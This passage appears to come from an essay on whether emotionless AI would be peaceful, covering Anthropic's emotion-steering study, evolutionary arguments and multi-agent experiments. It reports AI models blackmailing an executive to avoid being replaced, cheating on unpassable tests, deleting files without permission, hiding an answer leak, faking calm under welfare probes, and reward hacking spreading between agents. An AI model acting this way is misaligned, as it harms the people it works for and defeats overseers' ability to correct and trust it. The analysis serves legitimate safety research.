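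Some purposeful behaviour needs prediction as well as feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The three also describe how feedback fails in someone with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. The person may try to lift a glass of water and swing it more and more wildly until it spills. The person may want the water as much as anyone, but has trouble correcting errors.

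A thermostat is one of the simplest feedback devices. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, whatever caused the change. It can only measure temperature and switch the heating on or off. If someone opens a window, the heating burns more fuel because the thermostat can't close the window. If a lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat leaves the heating off even when the rest of the room is cold.

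A bacterium such as *E. coli* can find food even though it can't steer towards it. It swims in a roughly straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Receptors on its surface detect certain chemicals, and the cell compares their current level with the level a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, it waits longer before tumbling again, so on average it drifts towards the source. It has no nerves, and few people think it feels hungry. But it can't plan a way round an obstacle, and it will swim towards some chemicals that it can't use as food.

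AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, estimates its chance of winning from each position, looks many moves ahead and picks a move that does well in that search. It can give up stones now to gain territory later, and it can respond to plans it has never encountered. As far as anyone knows, it doesn't enjoy winning. But it can only place stones, and it couldn't look for an opponent or notice anything outside the game.

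Mitchell thinks it is misleading to say that AlphaGo has a goal. She cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "GOAL" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could show that it did what the old name had implied. This is good advice against assuming that AlphaGo wants to win as a person does, but a homing torpedo will hit a ship whatever engineers call the part that corrects its course.

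The thermostat, the bacterium and AlphaGo pursue goals without emotion, so not all goal-directed behaviour requires it. But an agent might still need emotion to choose among thousands of very different actions in an unfamiliar place, which is the kind of choice Elliot had trouble with.

### The work that curiosity does

A superintelligence would have to investigate things, or it would miss facts it needed, but it might not need to feel curious to do so. A raccoon investigates out of curiosity, as when it fiddles with a sealed container in the rubbish and sometimes finds food inside.

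On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this confuses what curiosity does with how humans do it. Curiosity leads us to look for information that is worth the effort of getting it, and an agent can estimate whether it is worth the effort without enjoying the search. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has a 1% chance of hiding something worth 500 units, and digging takes effort worth 2 units. Digging is then worth 0.01 × 500 − 2 = 3 units on average, so the agent digs. If digging took effort worth 10 units, the agent would leave the patch alone.

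In practice, an agent wouldn't know that the chance was 1%, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawk in the bathroom, but dig up odd patches of ground only when that took little effort. They think natural selection gave humans similar instincts, but much more slowly and with worse results. For example, people enjoyed stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, but students now find the physics of lightning boring, even though it is far more useful.

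They explain boredom in a similar way. Faced with a row of levers that pay out unknown amounts, an agent with limited time does best by trying several and then sticking with the most profitable one. It can work out when to stop exploring without getting bored with any lever. They also suggest that pain began as something like a thermostat, a reflex that pulled part of the body away from whatever was damaging it.

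A machine that already pursued its goals by calculation would have little reason to give itself emotions as well. For comparison, people open car doors to get in and out of cars. A drug that made opening them delightful wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and might distract some people from their shopping.

This argument is only about what is possible, and a real superintelligence might not work so neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome, but they accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Such a model could have a drive that served the same purpose as curiosity but seemed very strange to people.

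### Emotion as a way of ranking and interrupting

An agent that tried to calculate everything could run out of time. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that living things have to settle for good-enough choices because they have limited time, information and processing ability. Like Shermer, Borotschnig thinks emotions evolved as shortcuts for making such choices.

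Borotschnig proposes a machine that would store an emotional label with each memory. In a situation similar to a remembered one, the machine would reuse the old label, combine it with signals about its present needs and use the result to help choose its next action. This is close to what Damasio thinks somatic markers do. Borotschnig considers his machine too simple to have any experiences, so it would have the function of emotion without the feeling.

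Researchers have been designing artificial emotions of this kind for decades. In 1984, Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles with two light sensors connected directly to their motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a lamp as if it were afraid. If the wires cross, it charges at the lamp. Marsella and Gratch's far more elaborate EMA model assesses events by what they mean for the agent's goals, including how likely and how controllable they are. The resulting emotional state affects how the agent copes. In a design by Claudius Gros, an agent chooses between activities partly by how satisfying or boring they have been.

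Ranking options is useful even to simple animals. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) describes an animal that can see both a watering hole and a predator. It has to weigh water against danger, and perhaps against the time and energy needed to drink elsewhere. Spurrett argues that animals can compare such different things if they have preferences, by which he means internal states that represent how much options are worth. Preferences don't have to be conscious, and he thinks some insects probably have them. He also points out that no organism ranks all its options completely and consistently, partly because doing so takes resources.

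Whether to call any of this emotion depends on the definition. Ranking options seems too weak a test, because a satellite navigation system would pass it. But a superintelligence could plausibly meet Goldenberg and Gross's stricter standard, a temporary change in how the whole system works. For example, if it learned that its power supply was about to fail, it might drop its other work, think only about ways to keep the power on, and accept the first plan that seemed good enough. Most people would say that a person who behaved like that was frightened.

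If a superintelligence needed such states to pursue its goals, it wouldn't be emotionless on this definition, so the argument that it would be peaceful because it had no emotions wouldn't apply. Damasio's work doesn't support the claim that real goals require conscious feeling, since his markers can work without anyone noticing them. If goals require neither feeling nor functional emotion, a machine with neither could still have goals that conflicted with people's.

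Supporters of the argument for peace could make a narrower claim, that a machine would lack the emotions that start fights. It might have something like curiosity without anything like anger or pride. They would then need evidence about which emotions its training had produced, and something like fear could still make it dangerous to anyone who tried to cut off its power.

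## Whether AI systems are in fact emotionless

The argument that AI would be peaceful because it has no emotions can be tested, at least for today's language models. In the most detailed test so far, released in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for functional emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, made them stronger or weaker, and recorded what the model did.

### Finding the patterns

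A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it uses to work out what to write next. The researchers wanted to know whether different patterns in those numbers corresponded to different emotions, such as fear and pride. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, without naming it. Hollowell (2026) describes these steps in order to repeat them in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

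They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity. To find the pattern for "afraid", they averaged the activity across all the stories about fear, skipping the first few dozen words of each, where the emotion might not be clear yet. Then they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions to cancel out anything the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. They also removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

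A pattern found this way might respond only to words that often appear in frightening stories. To rule this out, the researchers gave the model messages from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the dose. Anthropic reports that as the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active. The differences among the patterns also largely matched how people rate emotions. The biggest difference was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The next biggest was between intense and mild emotions, and it correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity.

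Anthropic says a text predictor would have such patterns because they help it predict what people write. An angry customer, for example, writes a different message from a satisfied one. The model may also draw on what it has learned about people when it acts as an assistant, because developers can't specify what it should do in every situation.

### Testing whether the patterns do anything

The emotion patterns might go along with the model's behaviour without affecting it. Similarly, a thermometer's reading rises when a room gets warmer, but holding a match to the thermometer won't heat the room. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes.

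The researchers first tested the model's preferences among 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone cheat old people out of their savings. The model chose between two at a time, and the researchers used its choices to score each activity. It tended to prefer activities that activated the patterns for pleasant emotions. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. Something like emotion was therefore helping the model rank its options, which is close to the role Damasio gives emotion in people.

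The blackmail experiment used the scenario Boudry discusses, in which Claude reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" pattern was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, as one would expect if the pattern helps it follow other people's emotions. It then became active as the model wrote about its own position, and peaked when the model noted that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail. The pattern returned to its usual level when the model went back to ordinary emails.

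According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%. With "calm" suppressed, one reply read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone in these tests, so the figures show what such a model can do rather than what its users should expect.

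The researchers found the same thing in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than any general method could. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure, peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that would work on the test lists but not on others, and faded once the shortcut had passed. Steering towards "desperate" made this kind of cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

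These results support the popular idea that a calmer machine would do less harm. They also suggest that such a machine isn't emotionless, since researchers could hardly calm it if it had nothing like agitation.

### When calm makes things worse

A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair. This ruined the executive and left the model with no leverage, so strong "anger" made the model less effective at achieving its goal without making it less harmful.

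Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model had become less hesitant. This is a small piece of evidence that a machine without fear would be less restrained.

The cheating experiment also showed that a model can act on a functional emotion without expressing it. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more, wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical throughout.

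Results from a more capable model point the other way from the blackmail test. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic examined cases in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut the records of these sessions off just before the damage and let the model continue under steering. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model more likely to go ahead, while adding frustration or paranoia made it less likely. Without steering, patterns for pleasant emotions also tended to be more active before a destructive action than before a pause for thought.

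Anthropic thinks the pleasant patterns push the model to act immediately and the unpleasant ones push it to stop and think, which usually leads it to notice the risk. The researchers used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was worse.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the harms are different. The model resorted to blackmail in response to a threat, which calm made less pressing, but it deleted the wrong files through carelessness, which calm made worse. If this explanation is right, no single mood would make a machine safe, and the effect of calm would depend on whether the danger in a given case came from pressure or carelessness.

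"Calm" is one of the 171 patterns, so adding it didn't make the model emotionless. The researchers didn't remove all 171 and see whether the model still resorted to blackmail, which would be a closer test of how an emotionless machine behaves. Weakening "nervous" reduced one emotion without adding another, and it made the model behave worse.

### Emotions, or something that looks like them

Goldenberg and Gross think the term "functional emotions" is too strong, and they argue that the patterns are suspiciously consistent. Brain-imaging research hasn't found a consistent signature for each human emotion. The same emotion produces different brain activity across people and occasions because people interpret each situation afresh. A pattern that is the same whenever fear comes up looks to them more like the model's knowledge of fear than a state of fear. They add that the model's calculations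 follow the same fixed structure whichever pattern is present, so nothing narrows its attention or speeds up its decisions.

The Mythos results weaken that last point a little. Paranoia made the model stop and deliberate more often before acting, which at least changed how quickly it moved from a situation to an action. But the researchers produced this change artificially, and Goldenberg and Gross's standard requires a change that arises by itself and lasts for an episode.

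Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model may instead be representing the kind of situation it is in, such as running out of options or possibly being watched. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a search for "desperate" would find part of the pattern for "running out of options". Steering with the "desperate" pattern would then work only because it overlaps with the pattern for the situation.

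Peiris cites a case from the Mythos system card in which the model was trying to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" pattern rose as it got stuck and dropped when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris finds this satisfaction hard to explain as emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. This isn't a strong objection, because people are often pleased with wrong answers that they think are right, or that at least let them stop. A stronger objection is that "paranoia" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, even though one is an emotion and the other a character trait. Both patterns might simply signal that the situation calls for care.

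Peiris also proposes checking the emotion patterns in two sessions where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one of them, it had accidentally seen the answers to a task and made its estimate less precise so that nobody would suspect. Anthropic studied these sessions with a tool that picks out concepts such as "avoiding suspicion", but didn't report how active the emotion patterns were. If they were flat while the model was hiding its actions, then emotion doesn't drive this behaviour, and anyone watching for desperation would miss it.

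The choice between these accounts matters less for predicting whether AI would be peaceful than it does for psychology. In all of them, the model has internal states learned from human writing, and one of these states can more than triple the rate of blackmail. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the model is emotionless by their definition, but it still doesn't behave like the cool reasoner people imagine when they predict that an emotionless machine would have no reason for conflict.

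None of this is evidence that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic says the study can't show whether language models have experiences. The researchers also found no lasting emotional state. The patterns follow whatever is relevant to the next stretch of text, so when Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. A person stays jumpy for a while after a fright. Claude could sustain something similar only by repeatedly referring back to earlier text, which would make a grudge hard to hold after the conversation ended.

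### Attempts to repeat the study

Later work in 2026 gives much stronger support to the study's finding that the patterns exist than to its findings about what they do.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the patterns in two smaller models that anyone can download. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions was again the largest, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 with human ratings. The difference between intense and mild ones was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. They didn't try steering.

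Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had learned to predict text but hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. He also found the pleasant–unpleasant difference, with a correlation of 0.72. The intensity result was close to the original, but it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in the later stages of the model's processing, so he doesn't count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was already present in the numbers that the model assigns to each word before it takes context into account. That fits Goldenberg and Gross's suspicion that part of what the researchers found is the meaning of emotion words. Hollowell didn't test steering either.

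Steering has had more mixed results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that it worked as expected in all nine models tested, but the changes it lists are in how active the emotion patterns were, not in behavior such as blackmail. *Gemotions*, an informal project on the website Hugging Face, repeated the blackmail scenario with Gemma 4 31B. The model used blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. These differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance unless there were a great many runs. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

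Another difficulty is that disturbing a model in almost any way may change what it does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion patterns with random ones in two small models judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing the emotion patterns reduced accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than an equally large random change in one model, and by 1.10 points more in the other. With film reviews, the gaps were about half a point and could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

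Random disturbance is a poor explanation for the blackmail results, though, because steering with "desperate" and "calm" produced large changes in the blackmail rate in opposite directions. Emotion patterns may also be unusually powerful. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that steering other models with patterns for mathematical concepts had no measurable effect at the strength used in Claude's blackmail test.

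Ordinary text may be enough to produce effects like those of steering, so they could matter in practice even though only researchers use steering. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) warns that emotional context can change a series of decisions by a language-model agent even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

### Whether to describe AI in human terms

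On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people will be tempted to credit a model trained to imitate them with human traits. They deny that the imitation makes this any more valid, because an AI doesn't have to resemble people to imitate them well. They also warn against the opposite mistake, "mechanomorphism", which is assuming that an AI must be cold, rigid and unimaginative because it is a machine. They recommend asking what behaviour would help the AI succeed, as one would when predicting a chess program's next move.

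Anthropic thinks refusing to use human terms has risks of its own. It argues that "desperate", when applied to the model, describes a measurable pattern that affects its behaviour, and that people who avoid the word may miss what the model is about to do. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence favours Anthropic's view. The researchers examined the model's internals and found patterns that resemble human emotions in their arrangement and in some of their effects. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that imitation alone proves nothing about what is inside a model, but this evidence goes beyond imitation. Someone who considered only what would help the model succeed would not have predicted that it would throw away its leverage in a rage.

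But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly interested in much more capable systems, and the same example may support their view of those. A model that wastes its leverage when angry does worse at its task, so training that rewards success would tend to make this behavior less common. It would be less likely to weaken a state like the composed desperation in the cheating experiment, which got the tests to pass. Such training might leave a machine with the functional emotions that help it get results and few that reveal what it is doing.

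### A superintelligence with different training

How far these findings apply to a superintelligence depends first on whether it learns from human writing. Hollowell's base model had the patterns before anyone trained it to be an assistant, and Anthropic also concludes that Claude's came from its first stage of training. Later training changed how often they were active, making Sonnet 4.5 more "broody" and "reflective", and less "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". A superintelligence first trained on human writing would probably start with something like human emotions, though later training could change them.

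A system that learned only from trial and reward, as some game-playing programs do, would have no human emotions to copy, but it might still develop a general sense of things going well or badly. Hollowell describes a study in which Han and colleagues trained language models with rewards and found that the pattern for reward almost exactly matched the one for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. But those models had already read human text, and the reward training seems to have used a distinction that was partly there already, so nobody can infer from this study what a system that had never read anything would be like.

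Developers might also try to train the emotions out, but Anthropic warns that teaching a model not to express emotion might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach it to hide them. Training may even change the measurements. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a post on LessWrong, discusses tests of a later model, Mythos 5, whose emotion patterns looked happier when the questions came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team. The post suggests that training had taught the model to display positive emotions when it knew it was being tested, well enough to affect the probes' readings. If that is right, a superintelligence might appear calm, even in measurements of its internal state, only because it had learned to appear that way in tests.

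## What natural selection shows about minds without emotion

People on both sides of the debate appeal to natural selection, the process in which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. Some point out that this process has no feelings, yet it produced fangs and venom. Others, including LeCun and Zador, point out that it gave humans their urge to dominate and had no part in making computers. Still others think it will shape AI systems, or already does. Any one of these arguments could be right while the others are wrong.

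### Competition without feeling

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Suppose some rabbits run slightly faster than others (variation), and fast parents tend to have fast young (inheritance). If foxes catch more of the slow rabbits before they can breed, the fast ones leave more offspring (differential reproduction), and the next generation will be a little faster on average, even though no rabbit was trying to bring this about.

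Trees show how far such a process can go without a brain. A trunk takes a lot of material to build and makes almost no food. If every tree in a forest were one metre tall instead of thirty, each would get about as much light and save most of the wood. But in a forest of short trees, one that grows slightly taller shades its neighbours and makes more seeds. Its descendants spread until a tree has to be tall just to get enough light, and seedlings that fall behind die in the shade.

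Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make toxins called colicins, which kill closely related strains. A cell usually has to burst open to release the toxin, so the attacker dies too. Other cells of its strain survive because they carry a gene for a protein that neutralises the toxin, and they can then eat the food their rivals would have eaten. The behaviour persists because it helps other cells with the same genes.

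Parasitic wasps look much crueller. Many species lay their eggs inside a living caterpillar, and in some, the larvae eat the less essential tissues first, so the caterpillar stays alive until they are nearly grown. A person who did this would seem sadistic and would need to know anatomy. The larvae don't need that knowledge, because natural selection shaped their behaviour. Those that killed their host too early left fewer descendants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the similar example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets into cattle by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow it.

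The trees and bacteria are better evidence than the wasp, which has a nervous system and might feel something. They show that harmful competition doesn't require anger or any other emotion, either in the competitors or in the process that produced them.

Trees have no emotions, but they compete because they descend from trees that competed successfully. This doesn't show that things without emotion tend to compete, since rocks have no emotions either and don't compete. An AI would need a similar history of selection, or some other reason, to compete.

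Natural selection also doesn't plan. Trial and error does find solutions that engineers miss, and the biochemist Leslie Orgel joked that "evolution is cleverer than you are". But a planner in charge of the forest would have kept the trees short. Natural selection can't accept a loss now for a gain later, or notice that an arms race leaves everyone worse off. A superintelligence could do both, so it might avoid some of nature's waste, but it could also plan an attack years ahead.

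### The origin of anger and fear

Fear probably spread because it kept animals alive. An antelope that bolts at a rustle in the grass loses a few mouthfuls of food if the noise was only the wind, but one that stays put may die if it was a lion. Because a false alarm does so much less harm than a missed predator, natural selection favours nervous animals. Anger may have spread because an animal that fights back when a rival steals its food is less likely to be robbed again. Biologists can't watch these emotions evolve, so the details are uncertain, but few doubt that emotions helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

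This supports part of LeCun and Zador's argument. A machine that did not evolve has not inherited fear or anger from ancestors that needed them. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes the point by comparing AI with intelligent aliens, which would probably have evolved by natural selection and so might well share the human hunger for power. A machine designed by people need not share it. Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve.

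A machine can lack an emotion and still do what the emotion was for. Fear makes an antelope avoid damage, and a phone avoids damage by switching itself off when it overheats. Anger discourages people from taking advantage. A company can do the same without anger if it has a policy of suing everyone who copies its products, even when a lawsuit will cost more than it recovers. A machine that expected to deal with the same people repeatedly could retaliate for the same reason.

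The lack of an evolutionary history mainly rules out behaviour whose only purpose is to satisfy an emotion. A machine with no pride would have no reason to start a fight over a harmless insult. It could still have a reason to protect its power supply, as Omohundro's chess robot did.

Natural selection also produced affection and gratitude. Animals help their relatives, who share their genes, and sometimes help others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would make a very advanced AI kind to people, because it wouldn't be related to them and they might have little to offer in return.

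Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the missing history matters more than this, and uses deception as an example. A moth whose wings mislead predators doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have something at stake, because genes that produce convincing wings leave more copies. He argues that a language model in use has no such stake, since nothing about its future copies depends on whether it fools anyone. He therefore thinks such models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love produces only the appearance of romance.

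A model that was only continuing a story should stop lying when the story changes, whereas one with a lasting aim should keep lying wherever the truth would hinder that aim. But Boudry goes too far in saying that the model's future doesn't depend on fooling people. A model that seems more honest or capable than it is may be more likely to pass its tests and be released, and its developers may then base the next model on it. The remaining dispute is whether that amounts to natural selection.

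### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ in their goals and abilities, and new systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods. More accurate or cheaper systems spread because more people adopt and imitate them. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

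By "selfish" he means that a system behaves in ways that help it spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. Managers are more likely to switch off the first. If this happens in thousands of companies, most of the AI systems still running will be hard to switch off, even if none of them wants to survive.

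Rules can disappear in the same way. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks thinks careful developers could therefore build well-behaved systems and still lose to careless competitors.

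His prediction differs from the story of the paperclip machine. He thinks a machine with such a senseless obsession would do badly against rivals without one. He expects people to lose control gradually, rather than in a sudden takeover, as they hand over more decisions to whichever systems compete best.

Small advantages can have large effects over enough rounds of copying. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use have a trait that makes their owners reluctant to replace them, and that agents with the trait leave 5% more copies per round than the others. At the start, there is one agent with the trait for every 99 without it. Each round multiplies that ratio by 1.05, so the trait reaches half the population after n rounds, where

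1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

For much of that time, the change would be easy to overlook. After 50 rounds, only about 10% of agents would have the trait. It would reach half the population by round 94 and 99% by round 188. The first 94 rounds would take more than two thousand years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if companies replaced their agents every week.

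The result depends on the trait keeping its 5% advantage. If the owners also found and removed 10% of the agents with the trait each round, the ratio would be multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each time, and the trait would slowly disappear. If they removed only 3%, the factor would be about 1.02 and the trait would still take over, but it would take about 250 rounds to reach half the population. Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about whether people would keep that factor below 1.

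### Breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and rarely breed one that bites its owner. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates.

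By this test, AI systems are domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and chose what to train it to do; GPT-4 didn't produce it by copying itself and outcompeting other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection.

They don't claim that domestication makes AI systems safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that reproduce without supervision, but they doubt that ordinary commercial competition produces such systems.

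Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues in an appendix that developers aren't free to breed whatever systems they like, because a company that chooses a safer but less capable one may lose its customers. If competition determines the choice, he sees little point in distinguishing breeding from natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer with examples of industries that became safer under competition. Passengers prefer airlines that don't crash, regulators set standards, and courts make negligent companies pay. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has many more uses and its makers don't understand in detail how it works.

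The airline example shows that markets can favour safety when customers can recognise a failure and the company has to pay for it. Everyone can recognise a plane crash, but people may enjoy using a chatbot that flatters them, and a company may be pleased with an agent that hides its mistakes. Hendrycks warns that a system can spread by appearing useful when it isn't. He adds that some users may protect a system that outputs "please don't turn me off!", whether or not it feels anything. In these cases, users' choices would favour the trait that causes the problem.

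Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They are less reassured by human control of breeding, because people usually breed animals for traits like fur or milk, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals.

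Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have made chess programs no harder to control. But developers select AI agents for skill at using computers, persuading people and getting around unexpected obstacles, skills that would help a machine trying to escape control.

Müller and his colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and some people will select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred their own crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. He compares breeding for harmful traits to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, where the harm comes from the human desire for profit and not from blind evolution.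 He is right about the cause, but cigarettes have killed millions of people, so human control over a product does not by itself make it safe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge an AI system only by how it behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. That is true, but breeding without that knowledge has sometimes gone wrong, and *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. An AI system, unlike a dog, might also know what its breeders are looking for.

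Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness to pass its tests would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. But training might produce a slight selfish tendency by accident. Tests would then remove the systems that showed it and leave those that didn't, just as birds remove the moths they can see. In the worked example, this would be like the owners' detection rate falling from 10% to 3%. Boudry and Friederich think that the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and responding, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

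### Training and selection

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares natural selection to gradient descent, the standard method for training a model by adjusting its internal connections, because both strengthen what works and weaken what doesn't. Reinforcement learning is a closer match because rewarded answers become more common. As in nature, a trick that works for the wrong reason can survive as easily as a good solution.

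But natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, so staying alive long enough to breed is nearly always useful, while training favours whatever the developers decide to reward. A model rewarded for correct sums gets nothing extra for outlasting other models, so this training wouldn't favour resisting shutdown unless the model had to stay on to earn the reward. Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures."

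Whole AI systems compete after training, when developers decide which models to keep and customers decide which to use. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that, at least at first, people will decide which AI systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such competition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 AI agents the same difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a profitable survivor's instructions.

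In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but the agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They wrote about 310 tokens each at the start, so a typical agent lost about 210 units per round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and remembered nothing from one round to the next.

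Over ten runs of each version, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers in the second market, but agents that skipped their working wrote less and stayed in business, even though they got the sums wrong. By the end, their instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

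When the researchers instead replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. Rewording alone might therefore explain part of the rise in the first market. It can't easily explain the fall in the second, because rewording seemed, if anything, to raise accuracy.

This is the same kind of process that made trees tall, and it didn't require any agent to want anything. The researchers set the payment rules and controlled the copying, so the experiment was breeding and doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich. But it shows that breeders can get a trait they didn't select for because it comes with one they did. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that language models make more mistakes when they write less, but a company that rewarded its agents for speed or profit might not know what other traits it was selecting.

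### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents in much larger groups. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

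Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and behaviour varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty check every time.

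The study shows that a harmful behaviour, in this case cheating, can spread from agent to agent in a group of AI agents without anyone retraining them. But this isn't yet natural selection, because cheating didn't cause any agent to leave more copies. The underlying models stayed the same, and nobody copied the agents that passed or removed those that failed.

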